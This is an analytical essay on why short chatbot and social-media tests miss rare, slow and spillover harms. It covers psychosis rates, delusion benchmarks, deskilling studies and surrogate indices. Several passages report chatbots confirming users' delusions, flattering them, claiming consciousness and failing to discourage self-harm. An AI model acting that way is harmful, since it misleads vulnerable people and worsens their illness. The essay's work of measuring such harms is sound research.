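Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is more than five times as high and measures something different, as the table shows, so it is hard to see why Bergson and colleagues write that the first figure "converges with" the second.

| Source | What counts as a case | Out of whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
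| OpenAI | Messages in one week with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | A psychotic disorder, with notes describing chatbot use that made it worse | Patients receiving mental health care at one centre over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Østergaard and colleagues | Notes suggesting that a chatbot harmed the patient's mental health in any way | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 0.07% |

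OpenAI and the Vanderbilt researchers measured different things. If their figures were comparable, psychosis would be rarer among psychiatric patients over more than three years than among ordinary ChatGPT users in a single week. The Danish figure, 38 out of 54,000 or 0.07%, matches OpenAI's only by coincidence, because the Danish cases include eating disorders and OpenAI's include people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

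AI psychosis also looks very rare in the Vanderbilt data because the denominator is all 215,712 patients, most of whom presumably came for problems such as anxiety or depression. If 5% of all the patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group, or 20 times the published share. Nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot.

Taken at face value, the Vanderbilt rate is still too low for any ordinary limited rollout to detect. If a developer gave a new chatbot to 10,000 psychiatric patients for a month and read all their medical notes, it could expect to find about 0.03 documented cases.

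### The heaviest users

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analyzed responses from 952 of them. Participants answered a standard screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these caused. A score of 20 or more put someone in the elevated-risk group, though only a clinician's examination could confirm the risk.

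People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more often. Twenty-two per cent of these at-risk users used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of low-risk users. They also had about three times the odds of seeing the chatbot as a therapist. Buck and Maheux wrote questions about interactions that might involve delusions, such as using AI to reinforce paranoid or grandiose beliefs. Between 13% and 31% of at-risk users said that each one applied to them.

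Of the people in the survey who used AI several times a day, 47% were in the elevated-risk group, compared with 26% of those who used it less. An A/B test that counts frequent use as success would therefore give extra weight to at-risk people.

Participants answered the survey only once, so the percentages could have arisen because chatbots made people unwell or because unwell people turned to chatbots. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its members may use technology differently from other young adults.

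### Trials that lasted weeks

Random assignment could separate these explanations, since it would stop unwell people from choosing the chatbot more often than others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over 28 days, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a version of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

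In the final analysis, none of the assigned conditions had a clear overall effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned how much people used it, so, as with the survey, heavier use may not have caused those outcomes. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could compare voice with text, but not four weeks of ChatGPT with four weeks without it.

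In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives and relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

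That is reassuring about the average person who talks to Replika for a few minutes a day at a researcher's request, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot all night because they believe it loves them. Earlier trials of this kind also lasted only three to five weeks.

None of these trials could have detected an effect on psychosis. Fang and colleagues' 981 participants provided about 75 user-years, and detecting a 20% increase would take a million or more per group. At the ordinary rate of new psychotic illness in eastern England, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance of even one new case among that many people over that period.

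Observational studies can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI for companionship predicted lower wellbeing because users had less contact with others, which fits the proposed cycle. But people whose friendships are already failing may start using a companion app before their wellbeing falls, and app use would then predict a decline it did not cause.

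### Which comes first?

Some people have had delusions while using chatbots, and chatbots have agreed with those delusions. The disagreement is over what would have happened without the chatbots. People in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in a private theory. Before 2022, they might have spent their nights searching the web or writing in notebooks, and some would have been hospitalized anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing reports can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

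A chatbot could still do real harm without being the original cause of an illness. In the London case, the drugs may well have brought on the mania, but the man refused his medication and cited the chatbot's advice. A delusion that would have faded in a week might last for two months if a chatbot keeps confirming it, and a person can lose a job or a marriage in that time. Consistent with this, the Vanderbilt researchers identified six times as many cases of amplified symptoms as of new illness in healthy people. A study that counted only new diagnoses would miss most of this harm.

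Chatbots may also help some people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness and ease distress, but also that users can become dependent on them and neglect their human relationships. Of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, some have probably told nobody else, and a good reply could save a life. If ChatGPT prevented 100 suicides a year and contributed to 100 others, the total would not change, so neither effect would be visible in national statistics. The families of the people whose suicides it contributed to would still have a serious complaint, particularly if a better model could have prevented the same 100 suicides without contributing to the others.

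Østergaard thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, and wants governments to regulate them. Weak evidence is enough for a doctor to advise a patient with bipolar disorder to avoid all-night conversations with ChatGPT, because the patient gives up very little by following the advice. Withdrawing the product from hundreds of millions of people would require much stronger evidence.

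### Could a simulation have given warning?

A developer can decide that a chatbot shouldn't encourage delusions, and test for that before release, without settling the causal question. Until recently, most such tests were short. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. In one scenario, the user described a plan to found a cult as if it were a retreat, and every model handled it badly.

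In a study by Nicholls and colleagues, one researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and isolated man, in conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Lee gradually became convinced that the world is a computer simulation whose code he could edit. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious, and helped him keep a log of the evidence. The researchers then gave this transcript to five models, presenting the chatbot's lines as each model's own earlier replies, and sent 16 more messages from Lee. They repeated the test with only the first 50 turns, and again with no transcript. Human raters scored the replies.

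GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky answers, and tended to do worse as the transcript got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant mostly gave safe answers, and the long transcript made them intervene more firmly. They often admitted that their earlier replies were mistaken, and used the relationship with Lee to persuade him to seek help. Testing with only a first message, as many earlier studies did, would have underestimated both the danger of the first group and the safety of the second.

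The researchers tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was almost a year older than the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery. OpenAI could in principle have found the problem before releasing the model. The transcript is about 30,000 tokens long, well within GPT-4o's limit of 128,000, and Østergaard had described the kind of delusion to look for the year before that release. One researcher could have written a similar conversation in a few days, without involving patients or putting the public at risk.

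But hindsight made the test much easier to design. Nicholls and colleagues based Lee on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients, and neither source was available in early 2024. Someone at OpenAI would have had to pick an unproven hypothesis about psychosis from a long list of things that might go wrong, and then continue the test conversation for over 100 turns when 12 seemed thorough.

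The results also come from one fictional man with one delusion, and other researchers' findings were less encouraging. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the real chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm. All the model families they tested, including GPT and Claude, often behaved in ways linked to delusions, and newer models were not reliably better. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, rising to 41% when they were given 350 more messages of earlier conversation.

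## Slow harms: how much of an effect a short test sees

The calculations for rare harms assumed that a chatbot affects people from the day they start using it, but many harms develop more slowly. Someone who lets an AI write all their code may take months to lose the ability to write it themselves, and a two-week stage would show only the beginning of that loss.

### A model of delay

A simple model treats a slow effect like a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, which changes fastest at the start and then levels off. If the effect eventually reaches a size E, its size after time t is

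E(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ (tau) determines how quickly the effect appears. After a time τ, 63% of it has appeared, and after 3τ, 95% has.

If τ is one year, two weeks of use produce 3.8% of the full effect. The sample size needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a two-week stage needs about 700 times as many people as a test of the full effect. The table gives the visible share of the effect for other cases, with the increase in sample size in brackets.

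| Length of test | τ = 1 month | τ = 1 year | τ = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 37% (7 times) | 3.8% (700 times) | 0.8% (17,000 times) |
| 3 months | 95% (1.1 times) | 22% (20 times) | 4.9% (420 times) |
| 1 year | 100% (no increase) | 63% (2.5 times) | 18% (30 times) |

Suppose a chatbot eventually lowers people's scores on a wellbeing questionnaire by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a small effect. A test with about 390 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the full effect. If the effect builds up with a τ of one year, a test after two weeks needs 275,000 people per group for the same chance. To detect a 20% increase in psychosis, a two-week stage needed 45 million people per group when the effect began at once, and it needs about 29 billion if the increase builds up with a τ of one year.

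Even these numbers overstate what the test can detect, because they use the size of the effect on the last day. Averaged over the two weeks, the effect is only 1.9% of its full size, and detecting it requires a sample 2,800 times as large as the full effect would.

A big AI service could recruit 275,000 people. But it would be looking for a difference of less than 0.01 standard deviations, and a minor flaw in the experiment could shift the result by that much. For example, if unhappy users of the new version were slightly less likely to answer the questionnaire, the experiment could miss the harm, and adding more users would not correct this.

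### How long do effects take?

Companies that run online experiments have some evidence on how much of an effect short tests detect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

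According to the workshop, a change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows the curve, a one-week test measures about 15% of it. The effects of advertising can take longer to appear. When the music service Pandora varied how many adverts people heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. On the curve, that implies a τ of at least three months, so a two-week test would have measured at most about 14% of the eventual effect.

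These experiments measured how much people used a product. No comparable estimate of τ exists for losing a skill or a circle of friends, where τ could easily be several years.

### Effects that do not follow the curve

In the model, an effect starts to grow on the first day, but some harms may begin only after a threshold. A friendship survives three weeks of silence but may not survive a year of it. A junior doctor who checks every diagnosis with an AI may do well until the first night the system is down. A two-week test would miss both harms.

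An early benefit can also hide a later harm. Suppose a chatbot eventually gives people 1 unit of benefit, with a τ of one week, and 3 units of harm, with a τ of one year. After two weeks, the benefit has reached 0.86 and the harm only 0.11, so the chatbot looks clearly good. The harm catches up with the benefit after about five months, and in the long run people are 2 units worse off.

Facebook saw a reversal of this sort when it gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active than other users. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. They put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like enthusiasm in a short test,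 and then gradually came back less often.

Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and overrepresented in the published literature because they make interesting papers. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the team would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none.

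This is decent evidence about ordinary product changes, but two months is short, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look very good or very bad, so the long ones are not typical. The known reversals also tend to involve the quality of content, and a more flattering chatbot is arguably a change in quality. Most importantly, these experiments mainly count activity. If people use a product more in the second week and still do a year later, the results show no reversal, even if the product has made those people miserable.

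### Predicting a late outcome from an early one

Most developers won't wait a year for a result, so they look for a surrogate outcome, which can be measured early and stands in for one that takes longer to appear. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same outcome. A developer who knew that τ was one year could multiply a two-week result by 26, but this would also multiply the error by 26.

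Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a more elaborate method, the surrogate index, which combines many early measures into one prediction. The analyst starts with older records that include both the early measures, S, and the eventual outcome, Y, along with background characteristics such as age, X. From these, the analyst estimates the average outcome for people with given early measures:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

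The new experiment then only needs to run long enough to record S. The analyst uses μ to predict each participant's eventual outcome and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

Suppose that, in the older records, each weekly hour with friends that people lost during their first month with a chatbot was associated with a loneliness score two points higher a year later. If a new version reduces its users' time with friends by half an hour a week in the first month, the index predicts that their scores will be one point higher a year later.

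*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for this to work. The comparison between the two groups must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The new version must affect loneliness only through the early measures, a condition called surrogacy. If it also gradually ruins people's sleep, and S contains nothing about sleep, the prediction will miss that harm. Finally, the relationship between early measures and later outcomes must be the same as in the older records, which is called comparability. It might differ if those records came from a much less absorbing chatbot.

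The older records can also mislead because people who see less of their friends in the first month may already be depressed, and the depression may be what makes them lonely a year later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads to overestimating the long-term effect.

The same paper describes a worse failure, the surrogate paradox, in which the prediction has the wrong sign. In a hypothetical service, 90% of users would never leave and 10% are close to leaving. If a change leads the loyal users to spend ten more minutes a day on the service and the others five fewer, average use rises by 8.5 minutes a day, but more people quit.

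A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to improve the surrogate itself. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between use on day 7 and use on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 goes up, but there is no reason to expect more use on day 60. The problem is worse for AI developers because they can train a model directly on a measure, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score for GPT-5.

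Surrogates can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave estimates of a treatment's effect that, after the first month, were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But the company had revenue records to learn from. Nobody has a large set of records linking people's first weeks with a chatbot to their skills or friendships a few years later, so we cannot estimate μ for those outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. An index can therefore apply the results of a few long studies to many short ones, but someone has to run the long studies first.

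### How Google measured ad blindness

Google ran some of those long studies on its search advertisements. If a search page shows more ads, people click on more of them straight away. But if many of the ads are poor, people may learn over several months to ignore all of them, which the industry calls ads blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they separated this gradual learning from the immediate effect.

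Running an A/B test for longer did not isolate the learned effect. That effect was often much smaller than the immediate one, which varied with the season and with other changes to Google's systems. The researchers tried to subtract this variation with statistical models and found this effectively impossible.

They added a "post-period" instead. One group saw the changed pages, usually for about three months, while the other saw the normal ones. Then, in the post-period, both groups saw identical pages, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from what the first group had learned.

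A post-period produces no results until the treatment ends, so the team devised a second comparison that could run during the treatment. Each day, Google drew a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the ordinary pages, and showed them the changed pages for that day only. The long-term group saw the same changed pages that day, so the difference between the two groups was again due to learning, and the researchers could watch it grow.

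They did this for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to the exponential one above, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. The team then built models that could predict a new change's long-term effect from the quality of the ads, but the models could not do this for changes to the page's design.

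A short test might have supported showing more ads. Because of the long-term results, Google instead cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

The experiments tracked browser cookies rather than people, so anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain the results, because it would not explain why ad quality predicted the direction of the change. A bigger obstacle to copying the approach is that chatbot developers lack Google's financial incentive. Google loses revenue when people ignore ads, but a developer loses none when its chatbot's users lose a skill, and it may even gain because those users need the chatbot more.

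### Doctors who look without AI

The post-period is still a good design for studying skills, because researchers can let people work with an AI for a while, take it away, and see what they can do alone.

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors get worse at working without AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres during the three months before and after the centres introduced such software. They counted only the 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI.

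The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The software's arrival was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, detection may vary with the season, or it may already have been declining. The review calls the finding an early signal.

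If skill declined with a τ of one year, only 22% of the loss would have appeared after three months. A fall of 6 points by then would imply an eventual fall of 27 points, which would leave these doctors finding almost nothing. So either the AI was not the main cause, or its effect was much faster than the gradual decay of a skill. For instance, doctors used to a machine pointing things out might look less carefully when it is off.

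A longer study supports the idea of a temporary lapse. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

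| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might lose the habit of relying on the software once they no longer have it.

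That would reassure a hospital that turned its software off, but most hospitals that buy it will keep it on, and their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill. An average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases for the less experienced group, and ordinary practice over that time might have made up for any harm from AI. Three of the seven doctors in that group performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which does not rule out a modest lasting decline.

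Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using AI. This study has the same weakness, since doctors may improve over three years of practice with or without AI.

### Learning to program in an hour

Those doctors already had the skill. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) suggests that handing a task to AI is more harmful for people who are still learning it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, because earlier studies of handing mental work to machines had not covered learners.

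*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested something close to it. The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

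On average, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

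How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more interested in learning.

This experiment found a harm within an hour because it measured what people had failed to learn, which shows up much sooner than the loss of something they already know. A developer could run a similar test before release. But the quiz is a surrogate, and nobody has checked whether it predicts how good a programmer someone will be in two years. People who did badly might learn Trio the next time they needed it, or they might use AI again, learn nothing, and fall further behind each time. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills take months or years to form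 and call for studies of that length.

Their pilot studies suggest that keeping a comparison group off AI for a year may be close to impossible. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did, even though they were being paid and had to go without it for only an hour. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could watch recordings of participants' screens.

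### Judgement in real conversations

Judgement is harder to test than programming because there is often no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs that people were losing their judgement. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. Another Claude model rated that potential in each relevant conversation, from "none" to "severe".

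Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sent the results word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

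The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. They consider these figures lower bounds, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it. The ratings are also imprecise, because although Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate "moderate" from "severe".

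A rate per conversation can make a slow harm look rarer than it is. If conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality were scattered at random, 24% of people who talked to Claude once a day would have at least one within a year. They probably cluster among far fewer people, who each have many. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that those beliefs created. They could not test this because, for privacy reasons, they analysed single conversations and did not follow anyone over time.

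In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had also approved of the more flattering version.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released at about that time. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more and told it more about their lives.

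### When the product keeps changing

It would be hard to tell which model caused a harm, even with a perfect year-long experiment. OpenAI updated GPT-4o frequently, so someone who used ChatGPT for a year used a series of different products. Sigerson and colleagues list this "evolving treatment" among the unsolved problems of long experiments. Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* explains that Facebook's long-running comparison group, for example, measures the combined effect of many changes.

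The delay model shows how little the combined result says about each version. Suppose five versions follow one another over a year, each lasting a fifth of it, and τ is one year. Let E₁ to E₅ be the effects that each version would eventually have if people used it indefinitely. At the end of the year, the total effect is

0.08E₁ + 0.10E₂ + 0.12E₃ + 0.15E₄ + 0.18E₅

This is one equation with five unknowns. A measured harm of 0.63 units could mean that every version had an eventual effect of 1 unit, or that the first four were harmless and the fifth has an eventual effect of about 3.5 units. The developer should go back to the fourth version at once in the second case, but doing so would achieve nothing in the first.

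Measuring people at every change of version would give five equations, but each version would have had only ten weeks to act. In ten weeks, an effect with a τ of one year reaches about 18% of its full size, so the researchers would need at least 30 times as many people as they would to detect the full effect. The sum also assumes that the versions do not interact. If an early version taught people to trust the chatbot, a later one could do more harm than it would have alone.

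A rule that every new model must spend a year in limited release is therefore hard to defend. If τ is one year, a year-long release would still miss 37% of the eventual effect. A company that replaces its model every ten weeks would have about five models waiting, and by the time one passed, few people would want it. Members of the comparison group could also use a competitor's chatbot during the year, which would make the new model's effect look smaller than it was.

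A year-long study makes more sense if it tests a feature that many model versions share, such as remembering past conversations or giving learners finished code instead of explanations. Shen and Tamkin published their results in January 2026 but used an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was by then no longer ChatGPT's default. That doesn't make their finding obsolete, because newer models also write complete solutions. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect, since agents leave the user even less to do. If such a study showed that finished code stops beginners from learning, an AI developer could not undo the harm to people who had used the old model, but it could change how the next model responds to beginners.

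## Social media and wellbeing: when one person's use affects another

Even a year-long trial with a reliable comparison group would miss a harm that reached the comparison group too. Suppose pupils at a school start arranging their weekends on a new app. A girl who never installs it stops hearing about parties and becomes lonelier. If a researcher then compares her with the app's users, they will look better off partly because the app has made her lonelier.

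Social media is a good place to study this kind of interference because researchers have examined the same few platforms in very different ways. Some paid individuals to leave, and others compared whole communities before and after a platform arrived.

### A model of interference

Suppose a person's wellbeing depends on their own use of an app and on how many other people use it:

outcome = a + b × own use + c × share of others using

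Own use is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and the share of others who use the app runs from 0 to 1. The constant a is wellbeing in a world without the app, b is the effect of a person's own use, and c is the effect of everyone else using it. In this invented example, b is +0.2 and c is −0.5 standard deviations. The table shows how far the wellbeing of users and non-users is from a.

| Share of others using | Users | Non-users | Difference |
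|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.195 | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| 100% | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

An A/B test measures only the last column. Both groups live among the same people, so c affects them equally and cancels out when the developer subtracts one group's average from the other's. A developer who tested this app on 1% of the population would report a gain of 0.2. Full release would change everyone's wellbeing by b + c, a loss of 0.3.

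The harm is present in the 1% test, since both groups lose 0.005. But the developer could detect it only by comparing them with a third group that the test could not affect, such as people in another country. That comparison would need about 630,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference, and two countries are bound to differ by more than 0.005 for other reasons.

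In every row, users are better off than non-users, so each person has a reason to join and stay even when everyone would be happier without the app. Heavy use and loyal users are therefore not evidence against this kind of harm.

The effect of an app on a person probably depends on the share of their friends and classmates who use it, not the share of the whole population. If a test gives the app to 1% of people at random, most of them will have few or no friends who also have it. Giving the app to an entire school would create conditions much closer to a full release for its pupils, so releasing a product to one whole community after another can reveal effects that are hidden in a random sample.

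An important flaw in the model is that it gives a person's own use the same effect however many others join. Someone with no friends on a social network may find it dull, but they also have nobody there to envy. We can account for this by adding a fourth term, d × own use × share of others using. A small test then measures roughly b, while observing someone quit a network that everyone else still uses measures b + d. Full release produces b + c + d. The effect on non-users, c, still cancels out of any comparison between users and non-users who live among the same people.

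### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. After the trial, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

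That last result casts doubt on using people's choices to measure b. Many participants had presumably overestimated Facebook's value to them before they left. A company that judged the product by how much people used it, or by how much money they would want for giving it up, would have overestimated its benefit.

This trial had 1,637 people in its final sample, and a later one was about 20 times as large. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks. The rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving,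 and the results measure the effect of five extra weeks off.

At the end of the study, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A typical psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, improves wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations.

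Women aged 18 to 24 may have gained more than other groups from leaving Instagram, which improved their score by 0.111. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and checking many subgroups often turns up one that stands out by chance. But critics of Instagram had worried about young women before these results, so the finding is more credible than one from an arbitrary subgroup.

People who left a platform spent most of the freed time on other apps. App tracking, which covered about a quarter of participants, showed that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but about 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who left Instagram moved all of the time to other apps. The trial therefore compared Facebook with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and a little more time offline. If those apps affect mood in a similar way to Facebook, the trial would understate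 the combined effect of all of them.

In both trials, people left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. The trials therefore estimate the effect of one person's use when most others are also users, and they provide no information about c. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects could differ if many users left at the same time. They might be larger, because friends would go back to arranging parties in ways that included everyone, or smaller, because a person who leaves alone can still hear the news from friends who stayed, which would stop if everybody left.

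### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began with a limited rollout. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at one batch of colleges after another, and required an email address from a college on the list. It did not admit the general public until September 2006. The company expanded gradually because it had limited server capacity, wanted to stay exclusive, and wanted users to find people they already knew. As a result, whole communities got the product on different dates, although the company was not trying to study anyone's health.

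Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used those dates as a natural experiment. They established when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list the colleges. They then combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a survey that had asked students about their mental health since before Facebook existed.

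Their method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in students' mental health at colleges that have just received Facebook with the change at colleges that have not. Suppose that between two surveys, a score for poor mental health rises by 0.10 at the colleges with Facebook and by 0.02 at the others. The method treats the 0.02 as the change that would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining 0.08.

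The real estimate was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. That is equivalent to depression affecting about 27 students in every 100 instead of 25, and is roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The effect was larger for students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made them more prone to mental illness. These students became significantly more likely to be diagnosed with depression, see a therapist for it or take antidepressants.

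The harm also grew with time. Among students at the same college in the same survey, those with longer access to Facebook reported worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues could track this for at most two and a half years, and they note that people might eventually learn to protect themselves.

The method assumes that without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same path at all the colleges. This might not hold, because Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and students at the earliest ones already had worse mental health. But mental health in the groups had not been diverging before Facebook arrived, and allowing each batch of colleges its own steady trend reduced the estimate only to 0.077. Another change that reached each batch at the same time as Facebook could still explain the result, but it is hard to think of a plausible one.

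Students seem to have felt worse because they compared themselves with others. The effects were stronger among those with more reason to feel left out, such as students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also came to believe that their peers drank more, though their beliefs about peers' use of other drugs did not change. Such comparisons need one person to post and another to look, so they belong to the model's fourth term, d. A random 1% test would have missed most of this effect, even among the testers, because few of their friends would have been on the site.

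### How much of the harm came from other people's use?

About 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook account, and the health survey also covered the other 15%. The estimate of 0.085 therefore includes any effect Facebook had on students who never joined. In the simple model without the fourth term, a full release would have lowered wellbeing by 0.085 ÷ 0.85, or 0.1 standard deviations.

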